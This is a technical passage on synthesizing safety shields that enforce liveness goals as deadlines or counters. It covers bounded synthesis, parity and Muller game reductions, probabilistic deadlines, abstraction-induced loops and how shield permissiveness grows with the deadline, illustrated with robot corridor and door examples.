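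The automaton comes from the negation of the specification. It sometimes has several possible moves, because it has to guess where a violation begins. A run satisfies the specification exactly when every path the automaton can take along it visits rejecting states only finitely often. Bounded synthesis strengthens this condition by allowing each path at most b such visits, for a chosen number b.

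To build the game, a designer needs a deterministic way to follow all the paths at once. Filiot, Jin and Raskin, in *An Antichain Algorithm for LTL Realizability*, show that such an observer exists. For each state q of the automaton, it stores a number F(q):

- F(q) = −1 if no path on the history so far ends in q.
- Otherwise, F(q) is the largest number of rejecting states on any path that ends in q.

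When the run continues, the new value at a state q′ is the largest F(q) among the states q that have a path and a transition to q′, plus 1 if q′ is rejecting. If there is no such q, the value is −1. Only the largest number matters, because two paths that end in the same state can continue in the same ways, and the one with more visits to rejecting states so far reaches the limit first.

The forbidden event is F assigning a value above b to any automaton state. Every other function F assigns each state a value from −1 to b, so there are at most (b+2)^|Q| such functions, where |Q| is the number of states. With 10 states and b = 3, this is 5^10, or about 9.8 million, before multiplying by the size of the environment model.

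For the response requirement "every request is followed by a grant", the automaton needs an idle state, where it can always remain, and a rejecting waiting state. It can move to the waiting state on a request without a grant, and it can stay there as long as no grant comes. F(idle) is always 0. F(waiting) is −1 while no request is open and otherwise equals the waiting time that Horn and colleagues define, so limiting the count to b produces a response deadline of k = b. In this example, the observer uses only b+1 of the (b+2)² possible functions.

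The count differs from a clock when the automaton visits rejecting states only occasionally. For the robot that someone may push off its dock, the observer counts only the states in which the robot is away from the dock, so b = 2 suffices if the robot starts at the dock. Bounded synthesis can therefore handle some goals that a deadline cannot.

If a strategy with M memory states satisfies the specification, then b = M·|S|·|Q| is enough, where |S| is the size of the environment model. A path with more rejecting visits would repeat a combination of strategy memory, model state and rejecting automaton state, and the environment could repeat that loop forever. The general upper bounds on M are exponential in the size of the automaton, so in practice tools start with a small b and raise it. A strategy found at any b satisfies the original specification, but if the search fails at one b, a larger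 value may still work.

Filiot and colleagues reduce storage by ordering the functions. If the agent can win from F, it can also win from any function that is nowhere larger than F, since fewer visits so far never make winning harder. The algorithm therefore only needs to store the largest winning functions, which form an antichain, meaning that none lies below another. A table of ranks saves memory in the same way.

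Bounded synthesis yields a shield directly. The shield runs the observer and allows an action if the agent can still keep every count at or below b afterwards.

### From parity games to safety games

Parity games are a standard way to express requirements that combine several recurring events. Every state has a priority, which is a natural number, and the agent wins a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose a robot's dock has priority 0, its low-battery alarm state has priority 1, its backup socket has priority 2, and two hallway states have priority 3. The robot wins if it docks infinitely often, or if it uses the backup socket infinitely often and the alarm sounds only finitely often. It loses if it only wanders in the hallway.

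Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, turn any such game into a safety game with one counter for each odd priority p. The counter's limit n_p is the number of states with that priority. All counters start at 0 and follow these rules:

- A visit to a state of odd priority p adds 1 to the counter for p and resets the counters for all larger odd priorities.
- If the counter for p is already at its limit, the visit adds 1 to the counter for p−2 instead, as on an odometer, and resets all later ones. If that counter is also full, the carry continues.
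- If every counter the carry could reach is full, the system overflows.
- A visit to a state of even priority p resets the counters for all odd priorities larger than p.

Overflow is permanent, and it is the forbidden state. In the robot example, the alarm counter has limit 1 and the hallway counter has limit 2:

| State visited | Priority | Alarm counter | Hallway counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 3 | 0 | 1 |
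| hallway | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| backup socket | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| hallway | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| hallway | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| hallway | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alarm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hallway | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| alarm | 1 | overflow | overflow |

The rule for even priorities given here differs from the printed definition, which appears to contain an index error. As printed, a visit to an even priority p leaves the counter for p+1 unchanged. The dock would then not reset the alarm counter, and the next alarm would cause an overflow. The paper's proof relies on the reset, because it assumes that a priority's counter is 0 after any visit to a smaller even priority. Replacing p+1 with p−1 in the definition makes the proof work.

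A run without overflow always satisfies the parity condition. Suppose it didn't, so that the smallest priority occurring infinitely often were an odd number p. After the last visit to a smaller priority, only a carry can reset the counter for p or those before it. These counters together form one number, as on an odometer. Every visit to p increases that number, so the counters must eventually overflow.

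The other condition requires a strategy that avoids overflow wherever the agent can win. In a parity game, an agent that can win can do so with a memoryless strategy, one that depends only on the current state. Suppose such a winning strategy led to an overflow. The counter for some odd priority p would have to pass its limit, which takes n_p + 1 visits to states of priority p with no smaller even priority in between. Only n_p states have priority p, so one of them occurs twice. The smallest priority on the loop between those two visits is odd. Since the strategy is memoryless, the environment could repeat this loop forever and win, which is a contradiction.

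The safety game can be large because the number of counter settings is the product of n_p + 1 over all odd priorities p. Five odd priorities with nine states each give 100,000 settings for every state of the model. To avoid storing them all, Bernet and colleagues order the settings like odometer readings and prove that a lower setting is never worse for the agent. For each state, it is then enough to store the highest setting from which the agent can still win. A shield keeps track of the current setting and allows a move if the updated setting doesn't exceed the one stored for the next state. The resulting strategy allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy allows, though later moves may depend on the counters.

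### The special case of a recurring goal

For a recurring goal, goal states have priority 0 and all others have priority 1. Only one counter remains, which counts the non-goal states visited since the last goal state. Its limit is N, the total number of non-goal states. The shield therefore allows at most N non-goal states in a row, which is the recurring deadline of the previous section with k = N+1.

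The counter updates when the agent leaves a state, so when the agent enters a non-goal state s, the counter holds the number of non-goal states visited before s. From s, the agent may need rank(s) steps to reach the goal, and each step starts in a non-goal state. The highest winning reading at s is therefore N − rank(s), so the stored readings decrease as rank increases.

In the corridor, N = 8 gives k = 9. This is enough for the reduction to be correct, but a trip to cell 4 needs k = 12. If the robot has useful work in cell 4, the designer can raise the limit to 11, because runs without overflow satisfy the requirement under any finite limit.

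### Muller games and the general pattern

Muller games are the broadest standard class of this kind. The designer can freely label each set of states as winning or losing, and the agent wins if the set of states that the run visits infinitely often is labeled winning. Neider and colleagues use a scoring system to reduce these games to safety games. For each losing set, the score is the number of times the run has visited all of the set's states since it last left the set. If the run visits exactly the states of a losing set infinitely often, that set's score grows without limit.

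Wherever the agent can win, it has a strategy that keeps all these scores at 2 or below, so the forbidden event is a score of 3. This limit works for Muller games of any size, and no smaller limit works for all of them. In one example, the agent chooses in state 1 whether to go to state 0 or state 2, and it loses if it ends up alternating forever between state 1 and just one of the other two states. The environment decides how long to stay in state 0 or state 2 before returning to state 1. If the agent goes from 1 to 0 and the environment stays there for one extra step, the return to 1 completes the losing set {0, 1} for the second time. The agent has made no mistake, and it still wins by choosing state 2 next.

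The difficulty is the memory needed for the scores. For a Muller game with n states, the safety game may have up to (n!)³ states, which is about 1.7 million for n = 5 and about 5 × 10^19 for n = 10.

Neider and colleagues collect several requirements that reduce to safety in this way. In their games each player's move is a separate step.

| Requirement | Forbidden event |
|---|---|
| Reach a goal infinitely often | More non-goal states in a row than the game has non-goal states |
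| Eventually remain in a set of states | A second visit to the same state outside the set |
| Grant every request, with r kinds of request | A wait of more than \|V\|·r·2^(r+1) steps, where \|V\| is the number of states |
| Parity condition | n_p + 1 visits to an odd priority p with no smaller even priority in between |
| Muller condition | A score of 3 for a losing set |

All five methods yield shields, since the shield can run the automaton for the permitted histories alongside the environment model. But the limits guarantee only that some strategy remains, and they can be far from what a task needs. With two kinds of request and 100 states, the general limit on waiting is 1,600 steps, although many models of that size would allow a much shorter limit.

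The table also shows that a deadline is one choice among many. For instance, to eventually remain in a set, the agent must never repeat a state outside it, but it may leave the set at any time for a state it hasn't visited.

### Requirements that are safety in disguise

Some specifications contain the word "eventually" and still need no counter. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) give the example of a coffee machine with a coffee button and an emergency shutdown button. The formulas use X p, which means that p holds at the next step:

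- G (coffee → X (failure ∨ F brewing)): after a press of the coffee button, the machine signals a failure at the next step or eventually brews.
- G (shutdown → X G ¬brewing): after a press of the shutdown button, the machine never brews again.

The two formulas together are not a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider. A machine that hasn't yet brewed or signalled a failure after a request may still brew later, so no finite wait violates the formulas by itself. But the machine doesn't control its buttons, so it can't safely wait even one step. If it lets a step pass without brewing or signalling a failure, someone can press the shutdown button, and the machine can then no longer satisfy both formulas.

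Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the machine must immediately signal failure in response to every request. Read literally, their first formula also accepts a machine that starts brewing at the next step, so the exact replacement is G (coffee → X (failure ∨ brewing)). Both versions replace "eventually" with "at the next step" without anyone having to choose that deadline.

They call such specifications reactive safety properties. A specification belongs to this class if every system that violates it can produce some finite history that only violating systems can produce. The history may still have a continuation that satisfies the specification, as it does when nobody presses the shutdown button, but no system can guarantee one. Könighofer and colleagues use the same criterion to decide whether an output is wrong.

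Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that reactive safety properties are exactly the requirements on a system that one can check by testing each of its runs against an ordinary safety property. Their algorithm for recognizing these properties translates the specification into a deterministic parity automaton and removes every state from which no system can satisfy the rest of the specification. If the remaining automaton has no cycle that violates the parity condition, the specification is a reactive safety property, and the remaining automaton is an equivalent safety automaton. Deciding whether a specification is a reactive safety property can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

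A shield designer can use a similar test to check whether a deadline is necessary. A shield that only keeps the goal reachable restricts the agent to part of the model. If every cycle in this part contains a goal state, every run in it reaches the goal, so the shield already enforces arrival without a deadline.

Suppose a delivery drone uses one unit of charge at every step, even when it hovers, and cannot recharge on the way. No state can recur, because the charge is part of the state and always falls. The shield prevents the drone from wasting charge that it may need for the delivery, so the drone must eventually deliver the package. If the drone can land on a roof and wait there without using charge, the model has a cycle, and the shield allows the drone to wait there forever.

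## Goals that no fixed deadline can capture

The deadline encoding is sound for every k and every model, because any run that reaches the goal within k steps also reaches it eventually. Completeness is harder to achieve. It holds for a class of models if, whenever the agent can guarantee reaching the goal, it can also guarantee reaching it by some deadline. Where completeness fails, the agent can guarantee reaching the goal, but not by any fixed deadline, however large k is.

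Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009) observe in *From Liveness to Promptness* that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some k they do not know. Their logic, Prompt-LTL, adds a version of "eventually" whose waiting times must all stay below one bound. A specification that is realizable for one bound is realizable for every larger one, as Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann (2015) point out in *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time*. An algorithm can decide whether some bound works, although the smallest such bound may be doubly exponential in the length of the specification.

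### Finite games against a worst-case environment

The encoding is complete in the setting used so far, where the model is finite with n states, the environment may choose any outcome the model allows, and the agent must reach the goal once. In this setting, k = n−1 is realizable from every state in which the agent can guarantee both the goal and the ordinary safety requirements. The proof uses the sets R₀, R₁, R₂, … that define the ranks.

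No finite rank exceeds n−1. As noted earlier, every rank from 1 up to the largest finite one belongs to at least one non-goal state. There are at most n−1 non-goal states, because finite ranks exist only if at least one of the n states is a usable goal state.

It remains to show that the agent cannot guarantee the goal from a state with infinite rank. The environment can force a safety violation from any state outside W, so it is enough to consider a state s that is in W but not in the final set R. Every action in s has a possible outcome outside R, since otherwise s would have been added in the next round. The environment chooses that outcome. If the new state is in W, the same argument applies again, and otherwise the environment can force a safety violation. So the agent either violates a safety requirement or never reaches a usable goal state.

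Both facts are standard in game theory. *To Reach or not to Reach?* (2014) gives the limit on the number of rounds, and *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) explains why a state's round also limits the steps it needs. The corridor shows that n−1 cannot be improved in general. It has 9 states, made up of the dock and four cells that each count twice. Each rank from 0 to 8 belongs to exactly one state, and rank 8 belongs to the state with the robot in cell 4 and the flag clear.

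The result extends to goals with memory, such as "visit the depot and then the dock". In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018) prove that if a task written in linear temporal logic over finite runs is realizable, some strategy completes it in at most as many steps as the task's automaton has states. For recurring goals, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) note in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* that the agent can guarantee infinitely many visits from exactly the states where it can guarantee some bound on the gaps between visits.

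### A door that opens at random

Suppose a robot has to pass through a door that opens with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of earlier steps, and the robot tries the door at every step. It fails k times in a row with probability 2^−k, so it gets through eventually with probability 1. The chance that it is still outside is 1/1024, or about 0.1 per cent, after 10 steps and remains above zero after any fixed number of steps.

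The worst-case game ignores the probabilities, so its environment can keep the door shut forever. The robot's rank is therefore infinite, and neither "eventually" nor any deadline is realizable. Game theorists distinguish sure winning, in which every run satisfies the objective, from almost-sure winning, in which the objective is satisfied with probability 1. The robot wins almost surely but not surely, while a deadline shield built from the worst-case game requires the robot to arrive in every run.

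A probabilistic deadline asks instead that the agent arrive within k steps with probability at least 1−ε, for some small tolerance ε. Let qₙ(s) be the best chance of arriving from s within n steps. It is 1 for usable goal states. For other states q₀(s) = 0 and

qₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · qₙ(s′),

where the maximum runs over the actions that the ordinary safety shield allows, and the sum over the possible next states. At the door, qₙ = 1 − 2^−n.

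In a finite model, this weaker requirement restores completeness. If the agent can reach the goal with probability 1, it can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state. Under that strategy, every state the agent can visit has a path to the goal of at most n−1 steps, where n is the number of states. Let p be the smallest probability, over these states, of reaching the goal within n−1 steps. Then the probability of not having reached the goal after j·(n−1) steps is at most (1−p)^j, which falls below any positive ε as j grows.

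Enforcing the requirement step by step is more complicated than with ranks. The probabilistic shield of Koenighofer and colleagues allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk of an unsafe state below ε afterwards. If a missed deadline counts as the unsafe state, this shield can block every action even though the robot has made no mistake. In the door example with k = 10 and ε = 0.001, the shield allows the first attempt because the chance of missing the deadline is 1/1024, which is below ε. If the door stays shut, 9 steps remain and the chance rises to 1/512, so the shield allows nothing.

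One remedy is to let the tolerance depend on how each action turns out. The shield gives each possible outcome its own tolerance, keeping their probability-weighted average no higher than the current tolerance. Each outcome's tolerance must also be at least the smallest chance of a miss from there. At the door, the robot starts with a tolerance of 1/1024. Success gets a tolerance of 0 and failure gets 1/512, which average to 1/1024, so the second attempt is allowed. By induction on the number of steps, the overall chance of a miss never exceeds the initial tolerance. This also prevents the agent from taking the same small risk again and again. The drawback is that a risk counts against the agent even after it has turned out well, an objection Koenighofer and colleagues raise against rules that keep track of past risks.

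When a goal recurs, the small chance of missing each deadline accumulates. If the robot has 10 steps for the door on each of 1,000 trips, it has about a 62 per cent chance of missing at least one deadline.

A designer could restore certainty by assuming that the door never stays shut for 10 attempts in a row, which makes the rank in front of the door 10. But a door that opens at random breaks this assumption within the first 10 attempts with probability 1/1024, so the guarantee now depends on an assumption that carries the same 0.1 per cent risk. The risk is explicit in the probabilistic version, but the designer has to trust that each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and that the attempts are independent. If the door really opens with probability 0.4, the chance of missing a deadline of ten steps is 0.6 per cent, six times as high. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the door is jammed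 for good, no deadline brings the risk below 1 per cent.

### Promises to act eventually

In the corridor example, the rule that the person never blocks twice in a row can be weakened to require only that the corridor is clear at infinitely many steps. This fairness assumption rules out only an environment that obstructs the agent forever. A robot that always moves toward the dock will arrive after four clear steps. But for any k, the person can block the first k steps and still satisfy the assumption.

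The same reasoning applies to every promise that the environment can still keep after any finite history, whatever the agent does. If the environment can make the agent miss a deadline without the promise, it can also do so with the promise, because the miss happens at step k and the environment can keep its promise afterwards. So a deadline is realizable under such a promise only if it is realizable without it, even though the promise can make an otherwise unachievable goal achievable when there is no deadline.

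Camacho and colleagues prove with a small example that such specifications exist. The specification assumes that a signal x will eventually occur and requires the agent to act exactly when it does. Waiting for x is a winning strategy, but no strategy can guarantee finishing within a fixed number of steps B, because the environment could send x for the first time at step B+1. Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) conclude in *LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions* that assumptions about the environment have to refer to infinite runs, even when the agent's task ends after finitely many steps.

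Requiring the assumption to come true before the task ends produces a different error. Camacho and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean two rooms but may not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. They assume that the cat eventually leaves each room. If the specification is "if the cat leaves each room during the run, then both rooms get clean" and the robot decides when the run ends, it can stop after one step, before the cat has had time to leave both rooms. The condition is then false, so the robot satisfies the specification without cleaning anything.

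Such assumptions are common, partly because tools can generate them. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives conditions under which strong fairness on some of the environment's moves is enough to make a goal achievable. Strong fairness means that the environment takes a move infinitely often if the move is available infinitely often, but it puts no limit on how long the environment may take.

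To restore a deadline, the designer must also bound the promise. If the person blocks at most m times in a row, the model counts consecutive blocks instead of using a flag, and cell d has rank (m+1)·d when the count is zero. With m = 1 this gives the original ranks, and with m = 5 the robot needs k = 24 from cell 4.

A deadline requires a number that covers every environment the shield may meet, so knowing that some bound exists is not enough. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger study the assumption that each run has an unknown bound on how long a scheduler may ignore a process. This excludes a scheduler that postpones a process once, then twice in a row, then three times, and so on. They argue that this stronger assumption is realistic because a scheduler without randomness has finite memory in practice, and every fair scheduler with finite memory is bounded. However, any finite history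 is compatible with some bound, so the argument above applies and no k is realizable. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Prompt Linear Temporal Logic* (2020) studies synthesis in which both the environment's assumption and the system's guarantee carry bounds, and finds it complete for doubly exponential time, like ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic.

A bounded assumption is stronger but easier to check. If the person blocks m+1 times in a row, a monitor can detect the violation at once, whereas no finite record can show a violation of "clear infinitely often". Detection matters because, as Georgescu and colleagues note, a shield's behaviour is undefined with respect to its specification once an assumption fails. They monitor the assumptions at runtime and repair the specification after a violation, which works only if the violation can be detected in finite time.

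An unbounded promise can also be part of the goal. In one finite game that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, the agent makes a request and then enters a state where the environment may stay for any length of time before answering. The agent wins if it gets infinitely many answers or makes only finitely many requests, so it also wins if the environment never leaves the waiting state. The environment can exceed any fixed bound by answering each request later than the one before. The result for finite games doesn't cover this goal, which is neither a single visit nor a plain recurring goal.

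### Delays of any finite length

In an infinite model, the environment may be able to choose a delay of any finite length. Suppose a freight train crosses the robot's path. The environment chooses the number of wagons once, and one wagon passes per step. The robot always gets across eventually, but no fixed deadline of k steps works, because the train can have more than k wagons.

*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) uses ranking certificates to analyse an equivalent game. A certificate gives each state a number that the agent can make fall by at least 1 per step, without going below zero, until it reaches the goal. The number at the start therefore limits how many steps the game can last. In the train game, the starting number would have to be larger than every train length, so no certificate exists.

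They also prove that a certificate exists whenever the agent can win and the environment has only finitely many choices at each step, even if the game has infinitely many states. Suppose that under a winning strategy, some state has no limit on the number of steps it needs to reach the goal. Then one of its possible successors has no limit either, because if they all had limits, the largest plus one would be a limit for the original state. Repeating this argument gives an infinite run that never reaches the goal, so the strategy could not have been a winning one. The limit depends on the starting state, so if there are infinitely many starting states, there may be no single k that works for all of them.

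Restricting the environment to a limited range of values does not guarantee a fixed deadline. In another of their examples, a quantity y starts at 1 and the environment picks a number x between 0 and 1. If x is 0, the agent wins at once. Otherwise y falls by x at each step, and the agent wins when y drops below zero. If the environment picks x = 0.001, the game lasts about 1,000 steps, and smaller values make it last longer. To set a deadline, the designer needs a lower limit on the positive values of x. If x must be either 0 or at least 0.01, about 100 steps are enough.

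For trains, the extra assumption is a maximum length. A limit of 100 wagons gives a deadline of a little over 100 steps. These limits often have a physical basis, such as the length of the sidings, but the shield's guarantee now depends on them.

If no limit is credible, the shield can set the deadline once it detects the train. *Countdown games, and simulation on (succinct) one-counter nets* (2020) defines ranks for infinite games using ordinals, which continue beyond all the whole numbers.

 

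Under this definition, the robot has rank ω, the first ordinal after all the whole numbers, until the environment chooses the train. After that choice, the rank is a whole number, and the shield can count down from it. The robot is certain to arrive, because ordinals cannot decrease forever, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. The shield must also be able to observe the length of the train.

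### Loops that come from the abstraction

A finite model cannot have a separate state for every train length. It might instead have a single "train passing" state with a transition back to itself, which the environment could take forever. Abstraction creates such loops even when the real delay has a limit.

Suppose a robot drives down a 10-metre hallway at 0.4 metres per step, and the model divides the hallway into ten 1-metre cells. A robot 0.1 metres into a cell will be at 0.5 metres after one step, so a conservative model must include a transition from the cell to itself. In the game, the environment can take this transition at every step, so the rank is infinite and no deadline is realizable. The real robot leaves each cell within 3 steps and covers the hallway in 25. The result for finite games still holds, because the model makes "eventually" unrealizable too, even before the designer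 chooses a deadline.

*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) says the problem arises because the model has no memory and does not distinguish positions about to leave a cell from positions that will stay. The hallway's loops are genuine because the robot can actually remain in a cell for another step. Other loops are spurious and arise when a tool encloses the possible next positions in a box larger than necessary. For these, the paper recommends counterexample-guided refinement, which checks whether the real system can follow a violating run of the model and splits cells if it cannot.

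Peper and colleagues delete either kind of loop once they certify that the system always leaves the cell within some number of steps m. The computation starts with the whole cell and repeatedly narrows it to the positions where the robot could be after one more step without leaving. In the hallway, the interval from 0 to 1 shrinks to 0.4 to 1, then to 0.8 to 1, and then to nothing, so m = 3.

Deleting the loop is correct for "eventually" but not for a deadline. Without loops, the robot in the model leaves a cell at every step, so the rank is 10 for a trip that takes 25 steps. A shield with k = 12 would calculate 2 units of slack when there are none, and the robot would arrive late. The designer should replace the loop with a counter that allows at most m steps per cell. This gives a rank of 30, which is more than the real robot needs but safe.

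Peper and colleagues also offer a certificate based on simulating the robot from N random starting positions in the cell. If it leaves within m steps in all N simulations, then with confidence 1−γ the probability of leaving in time is at least γ^(1/N). For N = 100 and γ = 0.1 this is 97.7 per cent. (Their worked example gives 79 per cent because it takes the tenth root instead of the hundredth.) The robot might never leave from the remaining 2.3 per cent of positions, so a deadline based on this certificate is no longer certain. The samples are also spread evenly over the cell, whereas a robot enters near the edge, and in the hallway it takes longest to leave from there.

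These certificates apply to a system with a fixed controller. A shielded agent can switch actions halfway through a cell, so the certificate has to cover what happens if the agent keeps choosing the same action. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) uses assumptions of this form, called persistent live groups: if the agent persistently picks certain actions in a region, it eventually leaves that region. Such an assumption restores only "eventually", unless it includes a limit of m steps, which restores the deadline too. If the limit is proved from the robot's equations of motion, the designer doesn't have to trust anything new, because the abstraction already relied on those equations. A limit obtained by sampling adds a statistical assumption.

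*Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) shows that it is undecidable in general whether a loop can be eliminated, so no method can identify every harmless loop. Its algorithm eliminates loops that pass a sufficient test and keeps the rest. Keeping a loop is cautious because extra transitions can only raise ranks, but one remaining loop on the only route to the goal makes every deadline unrealizable. Anand and colleagues see a similar difficulty for shields that enforce unbounded liveness, because the abstraction would have to overapproximate behaviour for safety and underapproximate it for liveness. Although a deadline is formally a safety property, a shield that enforces one still needs a model in which the agent makes progress.

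## How a deadline limits the agent's freedom

Even when some deadline is realizable, a shield that enforces it blocks runs that would have reached the goal a little later. How much freedom the agent loses depends on the deadline k, and comparing shields for different values of k requires a precisely defined order on them.

A shield is a strategy that may leave the agent several actions at each point. Bernet and colleagues consider one winning strategy of this kind at least as permissive as another if, from every state, it allows every run the other allows. They give two practical reasons to prefer permissive strategies. If a fault makes an action temporarily unavailable, a permissive controller may have another one to use, and if engineers later add requirements, it leaves them more behaviour to choose from.

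### Only safety games have a most permissive winner

In a safety game, the ordinary shield allows every action that keeps the game in the winning region W. It is the most permissive winning strategy, because the environment can force a violation from any state outside W.

Bernet and colleagues also prove a converse. If a game has a most permissive winning strategy, one can mark each state as allowed or forbidden to get a safety game with the same most permissive winning strategy.

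The proof generalizes the earlier example of the agent that may wait or go. Suppose some infinite run P stays in W but loses, as waiting forever does. Take any winning strategy σ. For each number m, let σₘ follow P for m steps and then switch to σ, or switch sooner if the environment leaves P. Every σₘ wins, because the run is still in W when σₘ switches. In the example, σₘ is "wait m steps, then go".

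A strategy that is at least as permissive as every σₘ must allow every finite prefix of P. Since strategies decide from finite histories, it must then also allow P itself, which loses. So a most permissive winning strategy exists only if every run that stays in W wins. In that case, forbidding the states outside W gives the required safety game.

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) states the same limit in terms of specifications. A most permissive strategy exists if and only if the specification is a reactive safety property. The requirement "eventually brew", for example, turned out to mean "brew at the next step", which is a safety property, so it has a most permissive shield despite its wording.

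### A longer deadline allows more

For a fixed k, the product of the model and the countdown is a safety game, so each deadline has its own most permissive shield, which the rank rule describes. At the same point in the same run, a larger k leaves more steps before the deadline, so its shield allows every action that the shield for a smaller k allows.

A single shield that allows an action whenever some deadline shield in the chain does would let the agent wait forever, although no individual deadline shield does. If an action's possible successors all have finite rank, a large enough k leaves time for all of them, so the combined shield allows the action. The combined shield is therefore the one that only keeps the goal reachable.

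The chain stops growing only if no run can postpone arrival indefinitely, as with the delivery drone that uses charge at every step.

Let N be the number of non-goal states. A memoryless winning strategy never repeats a non-goal state before reaching the goal, so it arrives within N steps. The shield for k = N therefore allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy allows. Bernet and colleagues call such a strategy permissive, and they use counters to achieve the same for parity games, which cover more general goals. This standard is modest, since in the corridor, where N is 8, the shield for k = 8 gives a robot in cell 4 no choice at its first step.

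The next table shows how the choices grow. The robot starts in cell 4, and the person has not just blocked it. The last three columns give the latest time, in steps since the start, at which the shield allows the action while the flag is clear. The shield always allows a move toward the dock.

| Cell and action | Steps that must be left | k = 8 | k = 12 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, stay | 9 | never | 3 | 11 |
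| 3, move away | 9 | never | 3 | 11 |
| 3, stay | 7 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| 2, move away | 7 | never | 5 | 13 |
| 2, stay | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 1, move away | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 1, stay | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |

With k = 8, the robot can move away only from cell 1, and only if the person has let all three earlier moves through. It cannot reach cell 2 early enough to move away from there. Extending the deadline delays the loss of each option but doesn't change the order in which the robot loses them.

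Wen and colleagues measured how much this growth increases a learning agent's reward. A robot on a 3-by-3 grid must avoid a second robot and keep returning to one of two corner cells. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it stands diagonally to the other robot, and rewards are discounted by 10 per cent per step, so the total cannot exceed 10. A counter limits the number of moves between corner visits and so acts as a recurring deadline. From the best starting state, the worst-case reward of the learned strategy was 8.09 with a limit of 4, 9.46 with a limit of 10 and 9.86 with a limit of 20. Raising the limit from 4 to 6 added 0.77, but raising it from 14 to 20 added only 0.16, while the learning time more than tripled. Without a counter, the permissive strategy from their synthesis tool led to a reward of only 5.74.

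The loss in long-run average reward is easy to calculate. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) describes a game in which an agent earns 1 per step by waiting in one state but must visit another state infinitely often. By waiting longer before each successive visit, the agent can raise its average reward to 1. If at most k steps may pass between visits, the average cannot exceed (k−1)/k, which is 0.9 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 100.

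### The shield takes over late

The reward sometimes encourages the agent to delay. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that earns 10 for each step in its starting state and nothing in the goal state. Waiting one more step always raises its total, so no strategy that eventually reaches the goal is optimal. With a deadline of k steps, the optimal strategy is to wait for k−1 steps and then go to the goal.

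A deadline shield lets the agent delay until its slack runs out. Once the slack is 0, the shield allows only actions that lower the rank by at least 1 whatever the environment does. The agent then has to follow a route that is fastest against the worst environment, even if that route is poor in other respects. In the corridor, a robot that stays put whenever it can will reach the dock at step k−1 or k, however long the deadline is. If the person fails to block a move, the robot gains a unit of slack and uses it to stay put in the next cell.

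The guarantee is also most fragile at this point, because no slack is left to absorb a delay outside the model.

In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) encountered both problems in continuous time. They simulated a rocket that has to reach a landing pad within one second. For each moment, they computed the set of states from which the rocket can still get there in time. This set corresponds to the states with non-negative slack.

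Their least restrictive filter follows the rocket's ordinary controller inside the set. At the boundary, it switches to a second controller that steers for the pad at maximum thrust. The thrust changed abruptly, and the rocket finished slightly outside the pad. The simulation advanced in small time steps, which sometimes delayed the switch. A deadline shield avoids this error because it checks all possible successors before each action, but it is equally vulnerable to delays outside its model.

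### Intermediate deadlines and gradual limits

A designer can add an intermediate deadline to keep the agent from using all its slack at the start. Suppose the corridor robot has k = 12 and must also reach cell 2 by step 6. Getting there from cell 4 may take four steps, so the robot can waste only two steps before reaching cell 2, instead of four. It then has at least six steps left for the final stretch, which takes at most four.

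If the robot has useful work in cell 4 that takes four steps, the plain deadline allows it but the intermediate deadline does not. An intermediate deadline that names a place also rules out every route that bypasses it. A limit on the rank, such as "rank at most 4 by step 6", avoids this problem.

Some intermediate deadlines do not restrict the agent further because the final deadline already implies them. If the agent has not arrived after m steps, its rank is at most k−m. With k = 12, the robot is therefore in cell 2 or closer by step 8, so a separate deadline requiring this adds no restriction.

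Borquez and colleagues propose a more gradual method, smooth blending, which lets the rocket's margin from the boundary of the set shrink at a rate of at most γ times its current size. The guarantee of arrival holds for every γ ≥ 0. With a very small γ, the filter behaves like the controller that always steers for the pad, and with a very large one it intervenes only near the boundary. The flight's total penalty, which combined thrust and distance from the pad, was lowest at about γ = 1 and rose slightly beyond that. They recommend a high γ because it keeps most of the benefit without careful tuning.

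The same idea works with slack. For example, a shield could forbid any action that might use more than half of the agent's slack in one step. The deadline guarantee would still hold, because an action that minimizes the worst-case rank never lowers the slack. In the corridor, staying in place uses 1 unit of slack and moving away uses 3. A robot with a slack of 4 could therefore stay in place, but it would need a slack of at least 6 to move away. With a slack of 1, it could not stay in place either, so it would keep the last unit for an unexpected delay.

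A designer who only wants the reserve can get it with less restriction on the agent by building the shield for k = 11 when the real deadline is 12. That shield always keeps one unit of slack relative to the real deadline, and it still lets a robot with a slack of 4 move away.

### Measuring permissiveness by blocked moves

Comparing shields by the sets of runs they allow does not rank every pair. The shield for k = 11 lets the robot wait three steps in cell 4, which the shield with the intermediate deadline forbids. But the shield with the intermediate deadline allows some arrivals at step 12, which the shield for k = 11 forbids, so neither is more permissive than the other.

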